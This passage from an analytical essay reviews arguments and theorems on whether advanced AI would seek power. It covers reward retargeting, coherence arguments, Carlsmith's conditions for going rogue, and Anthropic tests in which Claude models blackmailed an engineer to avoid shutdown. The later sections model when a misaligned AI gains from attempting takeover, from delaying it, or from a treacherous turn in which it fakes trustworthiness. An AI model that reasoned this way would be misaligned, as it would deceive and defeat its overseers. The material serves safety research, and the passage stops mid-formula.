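Real AI systems don't follow optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a similar result without assuming optimality. It assumes instead that the agent's decisions are *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing some setting, such as the reward, can redirect the agent from one outcome to another.

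They illustrate this with a simplified Pac-Man. The player can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points. A player who picks the highest score will choose the ghost. If the ghost swaps scores with either fruit, though, the best choice may change:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
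| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

The agent survives in four of the six cases. More generally, suppose one can turn every setting that leads to death into *n* different settings that lead to survival, without using any of them twice. Then at least *n* times as many settings lead to survival as to death. This holds even if the agent doesn't maximise anything. For example, it could read a number from 1 to 6 and go to the ghost only on a 1. But the theorem doesn't apply to an agent that goes to the ghost whatever the setting.

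The theorem is so general that it can also imply the opposite of power-seeking, depending, as with Dreamland, on what one counts. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose that every action except down leads to death. An agent that scores final outcomes will usually go down, because staying alive leads to many more of them. But an agent that scores the five actions themselves will choose one of the other four under four-fifths of the rearrangements, and die. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents of this kind less worrying, and also less useful.

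Turner and Tadepalli also connect their theorem with capability. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never got out of the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, so no change in the reward could send it to another room. Changing the reward for a better algorithm, Go-Explore, could probably send it to many places. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods are often impressive because people can use them to produce many different results. If so, better methods would also be more likely to produce agents that seek power. A weak system can't stay switched on against its designers' wishes, even if that would be useful to it, so the lack of such behaviour in weak systems is not very reassuring.

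### Agents that have been through training

Thorstad argued that training might make most of the rearranged rewards unlikely. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to take training into account. They assume that the agent learns a goal for which everything it did in training was optimal. Many goals may meet this condition. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the training equally well. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

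Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a situation it never met in training, where it can shut down or carry on. Swapping the rewards of unfamiliar states doesn't change how well a goal fits the training, so goals with the rewards swapped are possible too. The agent gets the reward for shutting down only once, but it can return to some other states and collect their rewards repeatedly. If it can reach *n* such states and is patient enough, it will avoid shutdown for at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit, ignoring ties. This is the same fraction as in the toy case, although the proof is different.

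The assumptions Krakovna and Kramar list are demanding. The agent must have learned a goal, picked at random from all the goals that fit its training. Rewards can't be negative, because an agent facing only negative rewards would do best to shut down. The new situation must also be so different from training that the agent can't return to any state it visited there.

This last assumption makes training almost irrelevant to the agent's decision. Each state in the model has its own reward, so what the agent learned about familiar states needn't affect how it values unfamiliar ones. Real neural networks generalise. When the coin moved, the CoinRun agent kept doing something closely related to what it had done before, rather than acquiring random preferences. The theorem therefore shows that good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a new situation, but it gives little reason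 to think that the chance of bad behaviour is anywhere near *n*/(*n* + 1).

### Turner's later doubts

Turner later had serious doubts about this work. He came to think it was a mistake to treat the reward used in training as the trained system's goal. Reward changes the network during training and strengthens some behaviours, but the finished system need not be trying to get reward. Turner and Tadepalli mention this problem in a footnote and describe the idea that training instils some kind of goal as speculative.

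Turner also came to agree with a critic who had told him that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study, and he thought he had made a serious error by not listening earlier. The critic had pointed out that an optimal human, judged by reproductive success, would probably be born knowing a huge amount, which doesn't help predict what people actually do. Similarly, if developers train a new network on some arbitrary reward, it may settle into a mediocre routine long before it can make ambitious plans, whatever an optimal agent would do with the same reward.

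Turner still thinks the theorems are interesting when applied to a system that has goals of its own and uses them to plan. The larger argument is also about that kind of system, but whether training will produce one is an open question that can't be settled with the theorems.

### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow uses ordinary decision theory, rather than reinforcement learning, to ask which choices a superintelligent agent is more likely to make if we know nothing about its desires. He represents this ignorance by picking at random how much the agent wants each way the world could go, without favouring any of them in advance.

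Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its present desires, and keeping more choices open for later. He doesn't find a general bias towards the other things on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources or improving one's own thinking, though these may be useful to a particular agent in a particular situation.

A small example shows where the bias against chance comes from. Suppose an agent can have one outcome for certain, or pick one of two coin flips, each between two other outcomes. Each of the five outcomes has a value drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The certain outcome is the best option about 38% of the time, compared with the third of the time it would be if all three options were equally likely to be best. A coin flip is worth the average of two values, so it is less likely to be very good or very bad, and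 the best of three options is usually very good. The certain outcome is also more likely to be the worst of the three, but the agent can then choose another option.

An agent that prefers to leave less to chance might not attempt a takeover, since the attempt could itself be a huge gamble. A preference for keeping options open doesn't necessarily lead to takeover either. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering people could remove options, because there would be fewer agents left to deal with. This is a better reason not to kill people than not to control them, since people who have lost power are still there. Gallow also points out that wanting more options is different from wanting to maximize the chance of keeping them all. An agent that wants more options might leave one open without also acting to protect it.

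Gallow concludes that if we know almost nothing about an agent's desires, we can make only weak predictions about what it will do. Thorstad makes a similar point about designers. Without assumptions about the people who build an AI, a model can show at most that they should use some judgement, and it can't show how likely they are to fail.

### Tarsney's ways of comparing power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the most careful defence of the idea that power is useful for most goals. He too thinks the earlier theorems assume too much about rewards and surroundings, but he believes the idea contains some truth and tries to state that truth precisely.

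Tarsney's agent moves through a decision tree until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. At some points the agent chooses the next branch, and at others chance determines it. From any point in the tree, the agent can bring about a certain range of *lotteries*, meaning probability distributions over the outcomes. An agent with a wider range has more power. For instance, someone who can set the chance that a bill passes anywhere from 10% to 90% has more power over the bill than someone who can set it only between 40% and 60%.

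He then considers an agent that maximises expected utility and has random final goals. "Random" here requires only that the process that picks the goals doesn't favour any outcome in advance, doesn't rule out any pattern of preferences, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent between all the outcomes. Tarsney proves results for four ways in which one position can give an agent more power than another:

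| The more powerful position offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and at least one more | More than half the time |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to shift the probabilities in any direction | Always, except with probability zero |
| Every lottery the other offers after relabelling the outcomes, and at least one more | At least half the time |
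| Every lottery the other offers after relabelling, with room to shift the probabilities in any direction | More than half the time |

The bill illustrates the first two rows. Suppose one position lets the agent set the chance of passage anywhere between 40% and 60%, and a second lets it set the chance between 40% and 90%. An agent that wants the bill to pass will choose the second position. An agent that wants it to fail will be indifferent, because both positions let it lower the chance to 40%. But if the second position's range is 10% to 90%, every agent that cares whether the bill passes will prefer it.

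These results are nearly obvious. Gallow has criticized defining power so that it is useful more or less by definition, since being able to get what you want at no cost trivially helps you get it. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are elementary but thinks they still matter. If an agent would be strictly better off in a more powerful position, it will accept a small enough risk to get there. The results also cover some of the usual examples, such as survival and free information. An agent that no longer exists can't change anything, so it is stuck with one lottery. If it survives, it can usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has others to choose from. Free information never narrows that choice, because the agent can ignore it.

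A bigger problem is that real choices nearly always involve giving something up. Moving to a more influential job may mean losing a quiet life, so the new position doesn't offer everything the old one did. Comparisons after relabelling cover more cases, but Tarsney proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one an agent is more likely to choose under every way of picking random goals that he allows.

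Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each. Which position gives it more power?

An easy-to-please agent, which gives nine outcomes a utility of 1 and one disaster a utility of 0, should choose the power to rule out an outcome. This guarantees it a utility of 1, while the power to promote an outcome gives it an expected utility of 11/12. If the agent is hard to please, and gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0, it should choose the power to promote, which raises its expected utility from 1/9 to 1/4. The random process could produce mostly agents of either sort without favouring any particular outcome, so predicting the choice requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

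### When almost everything is within reach

Tarsney finds that these difficulties matter much less if an agent has a good chance of getting *absolute* power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can rule out the disaster and guarantee the triumph, so the easy-to-please agent and the hard-to-please agent no longer disagree. No position is better for an agent that maximises expected utility. Nobody could have absolute power in practice, but an agent that can bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as well off.

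Such an agent might accept large sacrifices or risks to get that far, especially if it would otherwise have little influence. It might not try if it expects to do very well without more power, or if trying would mean giving up a great deal. Tarsney contrasts this with a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power and those who chase it run great risks. In that world, we may be able to predict very little about what an AI will do from the fact that power is useful for most goals.

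This ties Usefulness to the capability gap. An AI that is only slightly better than people at planning and research might gain some computers by making an enemy of a government, or some influence by giving up its independence. Each position opens some possibilities and closes others, so we may not be able to tell which the AI would prefer without knowing its goals. An AI with a much larger lead might be able to get the computers, the influence and the independence together, and to overcome anyone who objected. The trade-offs that made power hard to rank would start to disappear, and AIs with very different goals would prefer the same position. The theorem doesn't establish how large the lead would have to be.

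Near-absolute power is also more closely tied to disempowering people than the kinds of power in the earlier theorems are. Power need not come at anyone's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. But if people want different things and refuse to give way, one party can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't stop it. An AI that could bring about nearly any outcome, including outcomes that people would resist, would have the kind of control this argument depends on.

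Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals, or that it will be hard to give them good ones. He does point out that an even chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry, so one needn't show that power-seeking is nearly certain. But if an AI will never get far enough ahead to have a real chance of near-absolute power, the argument has a problem before Success. Power might still be useful for most goals, but that would give us much less reason to expect the AI to seek it.

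## What kind of AI the argument assumes

The theorems about power assume an agent that already has goals and plans how to achieve them. The Agency and Wrong goals steps therefore have to show that a much smarter AI would be such an agent and that its goals would be misaligned. Both steps could be false even if the AI were better at science than every human scientist. For example, it might answer whatever people asked without caring what they did with the answers.

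### Planning, and caring what happens

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith lists conditions that an AI would have to meet before it sought power in the way the argument predicts. Four of them concern agency:

- The AI can search for plans, choose one by some criterion and carry it out.
- Its behaviour actually comes from this planning.
- It sticks to a plan for long enough to finish it.
- The plans it considers include going rogue, which means gaining or keeping power in harmful ways that its makers didn't intend.

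An AI can meet some of these conditions without the others. A language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, can write an excellent plan for a bank robbery in a thriller, but that plan doesn't guide the model's own actions. An AI that started plotting to gain control but moved on to an unrelated task the next day would also make little progress. To consider going rogue at all, an AI has to understand that it is a program, that particular people run it, and that power over them would be useful. Even then, it might never think of a rogue plan that it would have favored.

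Carlsmith also sets two conditions on the AI's motivation. The AI has to care at least a little about causing certain outcomes in the world, and it has to care about outcomes far enough in the future that it has time to gain power and then use it. The faster it can take over, the shorter that time can be. An AI that cares only about the next five years has no use for a takeover that needs ten, but it would have nearly five years to benefit from one that needs a month. A larger capability gap therefore makes the second condition easier to meet, even if the AI's goals stay the same.

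Developers are building most of this on purpose. A company that wants an AI to run an experiment, finish a week-long coding project or manage a business needs one that plans, carries out its plans persistently and aims at a result. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei says he expects AI before long that can do tasks lasting hours, days or weeks the way a smart employee would. Developers have no reason to want an AI that considers going rogue, but Carlsmith thinks an AI that can do this kind of work will also have the understanding needed to consider it. A planner that searches widely and knows how the world works will usually be able to see what power could do for it.

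He is less sure about the time horizon. Many of the tasks people want done are short, and he sees no strong commercial case for an AI that cares about the unlimited future. But some customers will want an AI to help a company grow over five years or to look after a pension. Training could also produce a long horizon by accident. An AI that learns to be harmless might take this to mean keeping harm low forever.

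Carlsmith believes that AI agents already meet many of these conditions. He also thinks people could get a lot of useful work out of AIs that don't meet them. For instance, an AI doesn't need to care what happens next year to check code for hidden back doors. The Agency step is therefore largely a prediction about what companies will choose to build. That prediction looks fairly safe, because an AI that can work alone for a week is worth much more to most customers than one that needs new instructions every hour.

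### Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

Omohundro and Tarsney assume an agent that maximises expected utility, but Carlsmith's conditions don't require an AI to maximise anything. Some writers think that any sufficiently capable agent would end up acting like an expected-utility maximiser, whatever its designers intended.

They rely on *coherence theorems*. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the classic one in the 1940s, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a short modern statement of it. The theorem concerns an agent that ranks lotteries, and it sets four conditions on the ranking:

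- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- *Continuity.* If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence.* Mixing the same chance of C into both A and B doesn't change which of them it prefers.

If the ranking meets all four, there is a function *u* that gives each outcome a number, and the agent prefers A to B exactly when

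E[*u*] under A > E[*u*] under B

where E stands for the expected value. The agent needn't calculate *u* or even represent it. It only has to choose as if it did.

The usual reason for expecting a real agent to meet these conditions is that an agent that violates them can lose something and gain nothing. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. If he starts with tea and pays a penny each time he swaps his drink for one he prefers, he will have his tea back after three swaps and be three pence poorer. According to the *coherence argument*, a sufficiently advanced agent would notice traps like this and change its preferences to avoid them.

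Completeness is the weak point. An agent might prefer a job in Paris with a bonus to the same job without it, but have no preference between either of them and a job in Rome. (It isn't indifferent, because then adding the bonus would make it prefer Paris.) The agent could swap Paris with the bonus for Rome, then Rome for Paris without the bonus, and end up worse off. But it could also refuse the second swap. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that such an agent can protect itself by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. *Absolutist AI* (2023) likewise notes that agents with incomplete preferences may follow strategies that leave them worse off, but that nobody can show they must. The arguments for the other conditions assume completeness, so they are weakened too.

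The philosopher Adam Bales has a more practical objection. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports his argument that behaving like an expected-utility maximiser can take a great deal of effort and brings only limited benefits. An inconsistency does no damage until somebody exploits it, but removing every inconsistency takes a lot of computation. For many utility functions, it takes more than any realistic computer could manage. Even thirty yes-or-no decisions allow more than a billion different plans. *Math for AI safety* treats the assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback of modelling an AI this way.

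Real AIs will therefore approximate a maximiser at best. This isn't very reassuring, since chess programs only approximate perfect play and still beat every human player. A bigger problem for the coherence argument is that its conclusion may rule out almost no behaviour. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that expected utility can describe any behaviour if utilities are assigned to whole histories of an agent's actions. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that gives 1 to the history in which it twitches in exactly that way and 0 to every other history. The robot is perfectly coherent, but it has no use for more resources.

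The argument from coherence to danger also needs the premise that the agent's utilities are about outcomes in the world, such as the number of paperclips. This is Carlsmith's first condition on motivation, and no theorem shows that an agent must meet it. Developers may well build agents that do, because they want results. But as *Absolutist AI* observes, they can also train an AI on rewards that depend on how it behaves as well as on what it achieves. The case for Agency is stronger if it rests on what companies want to build rather than on the coherence argument.

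### How wrong the goals have to be

Suppose companies do build agents with long-term goals, and some of those goals are misaligned. Thorstad thinks that people who go on to predict disaster often run together three different claims. Applied to power, they are:

- *Goal Realization.* Power would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit.* A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
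- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.* A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom states instrumental convergence as if the first claim implied the second. Thorstad replies that agents usually have several goals. Money would help him achieve many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that an agent can pursue some power without pursuing a catastrophic amount. He hopes his employer will keep paying him, but few people go as far as robbing a bank, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over humanity. He thinks most people wouldn't want such control even if they could have it.

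The Wrong goals step therefore has to show that an AI's goals will be wrong enough to make it dangerous. An AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the AI treats disempowering people as much less bad than it should. In *rapid swamping*, it values some other goal so highly that the progress it could feasibly make toward that goal would outweigh the harm of disempowering people.

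Suppose an AI values each new theorem it proves at 1 and disempowering humanity at −1,000,000. If control would let it prove another 50,000 theorems, it will leave people alone. It would take control if it valued disempowering humanity at only −1,000, which is underweighting. It would also take control if it kept the original values but control would let it prove another ten million theorems, which is swamping. In the swamping case, the AI has the same values but can do more with the world, so values that are safe in a weak AI can be dangerous in a stronger one. Designers could try to prevent this by making the value of theorems level off as the AI proves more of them, or by giving the AI a rule that no number of theorems can override, which is the approach *Absolutist AI* recommends.

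Defenders of the argument also reply to Thorstad that small differences in values matter more as overriding people becomes easier. Many people who would never terrify cashiers to rob a bank might be slow to return money that the bank had paid into their account by mistake. Carlsmith considers an AI that could take over very easily and in many ways. It would have little reason to fear failure, and if it had scruples about lying or violence, it could probably find a route that required little or none of either. It would then only have to like the result somewhat better than its best alternative.

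This is a good reply to anyone who relies on an AI's scruples about methods, but it is weaker if the AI objects to the result. If an AI thinks it very bad for people to lose control of their future, a gentle takeover is no more acceptable to it than a violent one. So the AI has to value people keeping control more than everything it could do with control itself. Ordinary decency might not include that, since a kind and honest AI could believe, correctly, that it would run hospitals better than people do.

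Thorstad doubts that training will go wrong badly enough to produce either kind of serious misalignment. The known cases of AIs learning the wrong thing mostly involve very simple systems. For example, one agent that was rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes put a bucket over its head. Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best at the time, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

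Language models no longer misread instructions in the way Russell feared. But describing good behaviour in a conversation is much easier than behaving well while working alone on a task, and a model might be able to do the first without doing the second.

### Amodei and the single-minded machine

Amodei discusses a version of the argument that starts from training. Developers train an AI on a wide variety of tasks, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug. Gaining power helps with many of them, so the AI learns either to want power for its own sake or to reason its way towards power whatever the task. It then treats the real world as another task and seeks power there. This version has an advantage over arguments that count possible goals, because it predicts what a particular kind of training will teach, and experiments could show that prediction to be wrong.

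Amodei doesn't accept the argument as a proof. He says that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat stories about AI systems turn out to be false, especially stories about how training on millions of tasks will generalise. He also thinks the argument tacitly assumes that an AI will pursue one narrow goal and choose its actions purely by their consequences. According to Amodei, Anthropic's research shows that models are much messier than this. They first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, from which they acquire a wide range of humanlike characters, or *personas*. Later training mostly selects among these personas rather than giving the model a new goal. It can also teach a model methods for doing its work, so the model doesn't have to derive them from its goals.

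Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls this a straw man and quotes an answer from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. Yudkowsky explains that writers used an AI that wanted only paperclips because it is simpler to describe. He says an AI might value paperclips at 2, staples at 3, giant mechanical clocks at 1,000 and a hundred other things besides, with the value of each levelling off at its own rate, and the result would be the same.

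Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals doesn't matter in itself, but their content does. The things he lists are all objects to manufacture. If the AI also wanted people to keep running their own affairs, and gave that goal enough weight, it would have a strong reason not to take over. Mowshowitz allows for this when he says that power is useful for any goal it doesn't directly contradict. The disagreement is then about whether training is likely to give an AI that goal with enough weight.

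Mowshowitz also denies that the argument requires an AI that judges actions by their consequences. He says a system devoted to virtue would conclude that it is good to become more powerful, and so would most systems that follow rules, even if they stayed within those rules. He may be right, but seeking power in this sense need not mean trying to take over the world. A charity that obeys the law and wants a bigger budget is also seeking power in this sense.

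Mowshowitz replies that the complexity won't last. He sees the humanlike psychology of current models as a way of coping with their limitations, and he expects it to fade as the limitations do, much as it does when people become very advanced at something. A chess grandmaster does play more like a machine than a beginner does, but she has only become better at winning, and she may still love her children more than chess. An AI could likewise become a far better planner and keep its scruples. It is more likely to lose them if its training rewards only results, because a scruple that lowers the score will then tend to weaken. Mowshowitz could turn out to be right in that case, but the cause would be the training rather than the intelligence.

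Amodei does accept what he calls a more moderate version of the pessimistic view, in which AI models develop strange behaviours that nobody wanted. Some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, increasingly so as models learn to do longer tasks, and some will be destructive. An AI might copy the rebellious machines in science fiction. It might decide that people deserve to die because they eat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and must eliminate all the other players to win. It might also have a power-hungry personality, like a person who enjoys being an evil mastermind more than anything the scheme would achieve.

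Most of these dangers don't depend on control being useful for almost any goal, so someone who rejects the Usefulness step should still take them seriously. But they also give less reason to expect disaster, because Amodei's version requires an AI to develop one of the destructive oddities and stick to it, while the classic argument requires only a misaligned goal of nearly any kind. Harlan Stewart, another critic Mowshowitz quotes, complains that Amodei misplaces the burden of proof by asking for definitive proof of catastrophe before changing course. That is a fair complaint about what companies should do, but it doesn't make the classic argument any more likely to be true.

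### Whether trained scruples carry over

Thorstad and Amodei both rely on AIs having something like scruples. An AI will meet situations its developers never thought of, so its scruples have to hold there too. Some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic, which is studying its own products.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why some Claude models had behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In these tests, a model works with email and other tools and can achieve its goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. The safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, which had been enough for chatbots but didn't reliably carry over to models working with tools. GPT-4o's sensible answer to Thorstad is therefore weak evidence of how a model would act when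 working with tools.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios in which the AI always behaved properly and which were very similar to the tests. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the training examples also discussed its ethics and values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this material.

They then tried conversations much less like the tests, which they called "difficult advice". In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. They worked as well as the largest set of test-like scenarios with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should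 act and why. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%.

In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. This fits Amodei's picture of personas, since the stories seem to have changed what sort of character the model expected an AI to be. A test about sabotaging research exposes a weakness in that picture, because Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. If a model's scruples belong to one character, it may not keep them when it plays another.

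Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements survived further reinforcement learning, but the tasks in that training were themselves meant to make the model harmless. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating. That is the harder test, because the argument Amodei describes is about what an AI learns from succeeding at its tasks.

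Other work has similar results and leaves the same question open. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Anthropic notes in its summary that nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) also found that beneficial traits spread to new subjects and persisted under hostile prompts. It notes, however, that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave much more broadly.

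Lindsey (2026) was less encouraging in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that December, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov's results, which showed that training can carry over when done well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already shown the more common outcome. After training on scenarios like the tests, it almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributes a series of real break-ins by Claude models partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

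The argument assumes an AI that could successfully go rogue, which none of these experiments can reproduce. No model in Kutasov's tests, for example, could have taken over anything. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith separates situations in which an AI could succeed at going rogue from those in which it couldn't. Developers have to train and test AIs where failure is survivable, and then hope that the good behaviour continues when a failure could be catastrophic.

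This is one reason someone can admire current models and still fear later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most current language models pretty well aligned. He would probably choose the values that Claude 3 Opus would hold after ideal reflection over those of a typical human, but he remains very worried about future systems. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 essay, raises the possibility that very capable models will learn to game their training, behaving well because they understand what it rewards. If they do this however developers arrange the details of training, none of the methods for shaping how training generalises will work. A model that games its training could pass every test it recognised as a test, whatever its values.

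## Why control would come first

Suppose an AI has a misaligned long-term goal and no scruples strong enough to stop it from pursuing that goal. Control would help it, but if it tried to get control and failed, people could delete it. It could instead keep working for people in return for part of what it wants, or behave well for now and try to get control later. According to the Priority step, a capable enough AI would put control ahead of these alternatives.

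### When an attempt pays

Write *C* for the value to the AI of having control, *F* for the value of trying and failing, and *S* for the value of steady cooperation. If an attempt succeeds with probability *q*, its expected utility is *qC* + (1 − *q*)*F*. This is better than cooperating when

*q* > (*S* − *F*)/(*C* − *F*)

If we set *C* = 1 and *F* = 0, the right-hand side is *S*. Suppose that cooperation would get the AI a tenth of the resources that control would. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, as a paperclip maker might, *S* is 0.1, and an attempt is worthwhile once the chance of success exceeds 10%. If value rises with the square root of resources, *S* is about 0.32, so the threshold is about 32%. Such an AI is risk-averse, and would rather have a tenth of the resources for certain than a 30% chance of having them all. An AI with an easily satisfied goal might get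 90% of the value from cooperating, and would then need a 90% chance of success.

Other goals make an AI more reckless. If it wants to run a single calculation that needs half the world's computers, having a tenth of them is no better than having none. *S* then equals *F*, and the AI should take any chance of success, however small. The same is true of an AI that expects people to delete it next week even if it cooperates.

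Failure can also be worse for the AI than getting nothing, because the people who defeat it might replace it with one that works against its goal. If that makes *F* equal to −1, the AI that gets 0.1 from cooperating needs a 55% chance of success instead of 10%.

### Easy takeovers and gambles

Carlsmith thinks that people who appeal to instrumental convergence often skip this comparison, and that he did so himself in some earlier work. He compares the AI's best option that involves going rogue with its best option that doesn't, and names four things that decide between them:

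- *Satisfaction* is how much the AI likes its best non-rogue option.
- *Ambition* is how much it values the power it would gain.
- *Inhibition* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to gain that power.
- *Failure aversion* is how much it wants to avoid trying and failing.

His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, but even then she would have to move abroad under a false name. On the scale above, where a successful theft is worth 1 and an unsuccessful one 0, she should steal only if she rates her present life below 0.5. If she also hates lying and stealing, and this halves the value of success to her, the threshold falls to 0.25.

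People can try to change all four quantities. Carlsmith separates *motivation control*, which shapes what an AI wants, from *option control*, which shapes what it can do. Societies use both against crime, by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by putting locks on doors. He thinks AI safety researchers have concentrated too much on the extremes, where either the AI can be trusted with any amount of power or the restrictions would hold against any AI. An AI that only mildly wants control, has a fairly good life without it and would probably fail to get it may be safe enough for some purposes, although none of these facts alone would make it safe.

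Failure aversion restrains the AI only while a takeover would be a gamble. Many people could perhaps rob the local chemist and get away with it, but the real chance of getting caught matters to them. Carlsmith calls power-seeking *easy* when an attempt is very likely to succeed. When *q* is close to 1, failure aversion hardly matters, and the AI should attempt a takeover whenever *C* is greater than *S*. Even the easily satisfied AI would attempt one at a 95% chance of success.

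Carlsmith thinks the classic argument gets much of its force from assuming that the AI has a decisive strategic advantage and many ways to use it. He finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence would have such an advantage if capabilities rose very fast, but far from certain, because slightly weaker AIs would already be guarding it and competing with it. Priority therefore depends heavily on Success. If the AI is sure to win, Priority needs little further argument. If it has a 20% chance and failure is worth nothing to it, someone has to show that cooperating would get it less than a fifth of the value of control.

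### Waiting for a better chance

Even if an AI expects to gain from trying to take control now, it might expect to gain more by waiting. Suppose it has a 30% chance of success now and would have a 90% chance in a year, but there is a 20% risk that people will replace it first. If it waits, its overall chance is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. It would do better to act now only if the risk of replacement were above two-thirds.

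The same reasoning works over longer periods. Suppose a takeover attempt has a 5% chance of success in the first year, 30% in the second and 90% in the third, and the AI has a 20% risk of being replaced between one year and the next. Cooperating throughout is worth 0.1. In the third year, the AI should attempt a takeover, since 0.9 is more than 0.1. In the second, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, and acting only 0.3. In the first, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.72, or about 0.58, and acting only 0.05. The AI therefore cooperates for two years and attempts a takeover in the third, although its goal never changes.

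In what Bostrom called a *treacherous turn*, a misaligned AI cooperates while it is weak because cooperating serves its goal, and stops once it is strong enough that defying people serves its goal better. It also has a reason to seem more trustworthy than it is, since people are then less likely to replace it. While it was weak, it would behave like an AI that had no interest in control. Its good record would therefore tell people little about how it would act once it was strong, unless they could inspect its goals directly or show that it was incapable of this kind of planning.

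The calculation assumes that the AI that waits is the one that grows stronger. At present, AI companies make most of their progress by training new models and retiring old ones. A model that waits may be replaced, and its successor's greater strength is useless to it unless the successor shares its goal. Suppose a company replaces its model every year, and each year's model faces the odds above. The first-year model cooperates, because its 5% chance of success is less than the 10% it needs. The second-year model attempts a takeover at 30%, because it can't wait for better odds. Frequent replacement would bring a takeover attempt forward to a time when it would probably fail. People could prevent that attempt too if they could make cooperation worth more than 0.3 to the model.

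In this step, "first" means that the AI would seek control before pursuing its final goal on a large scale in ways that people would notice and oppose, such as converting farmland into data centres. It need not seek control immediately, and it can keep pursuing the goal in the meantime. An AI whose goal is to calculate pi might spend years doing accounts for its owners and calculating digits on whatever computers they gave it. A patient agent loses very little by putting off large-scale pursuit of its goal. If it could use control for a thousand years, a year's delay would lose it about a thousandth of the total.

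### Acting at once or never

A formal model without any waiting gives a very different picture. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AI that earns a reward *r* at every step until people switch it off, which happens with probability *p* per step. The AI can confront them at a one-off cost, written here as *K*, and it then runs forever without interruption. If γ is the discount rate, the two policies are worth

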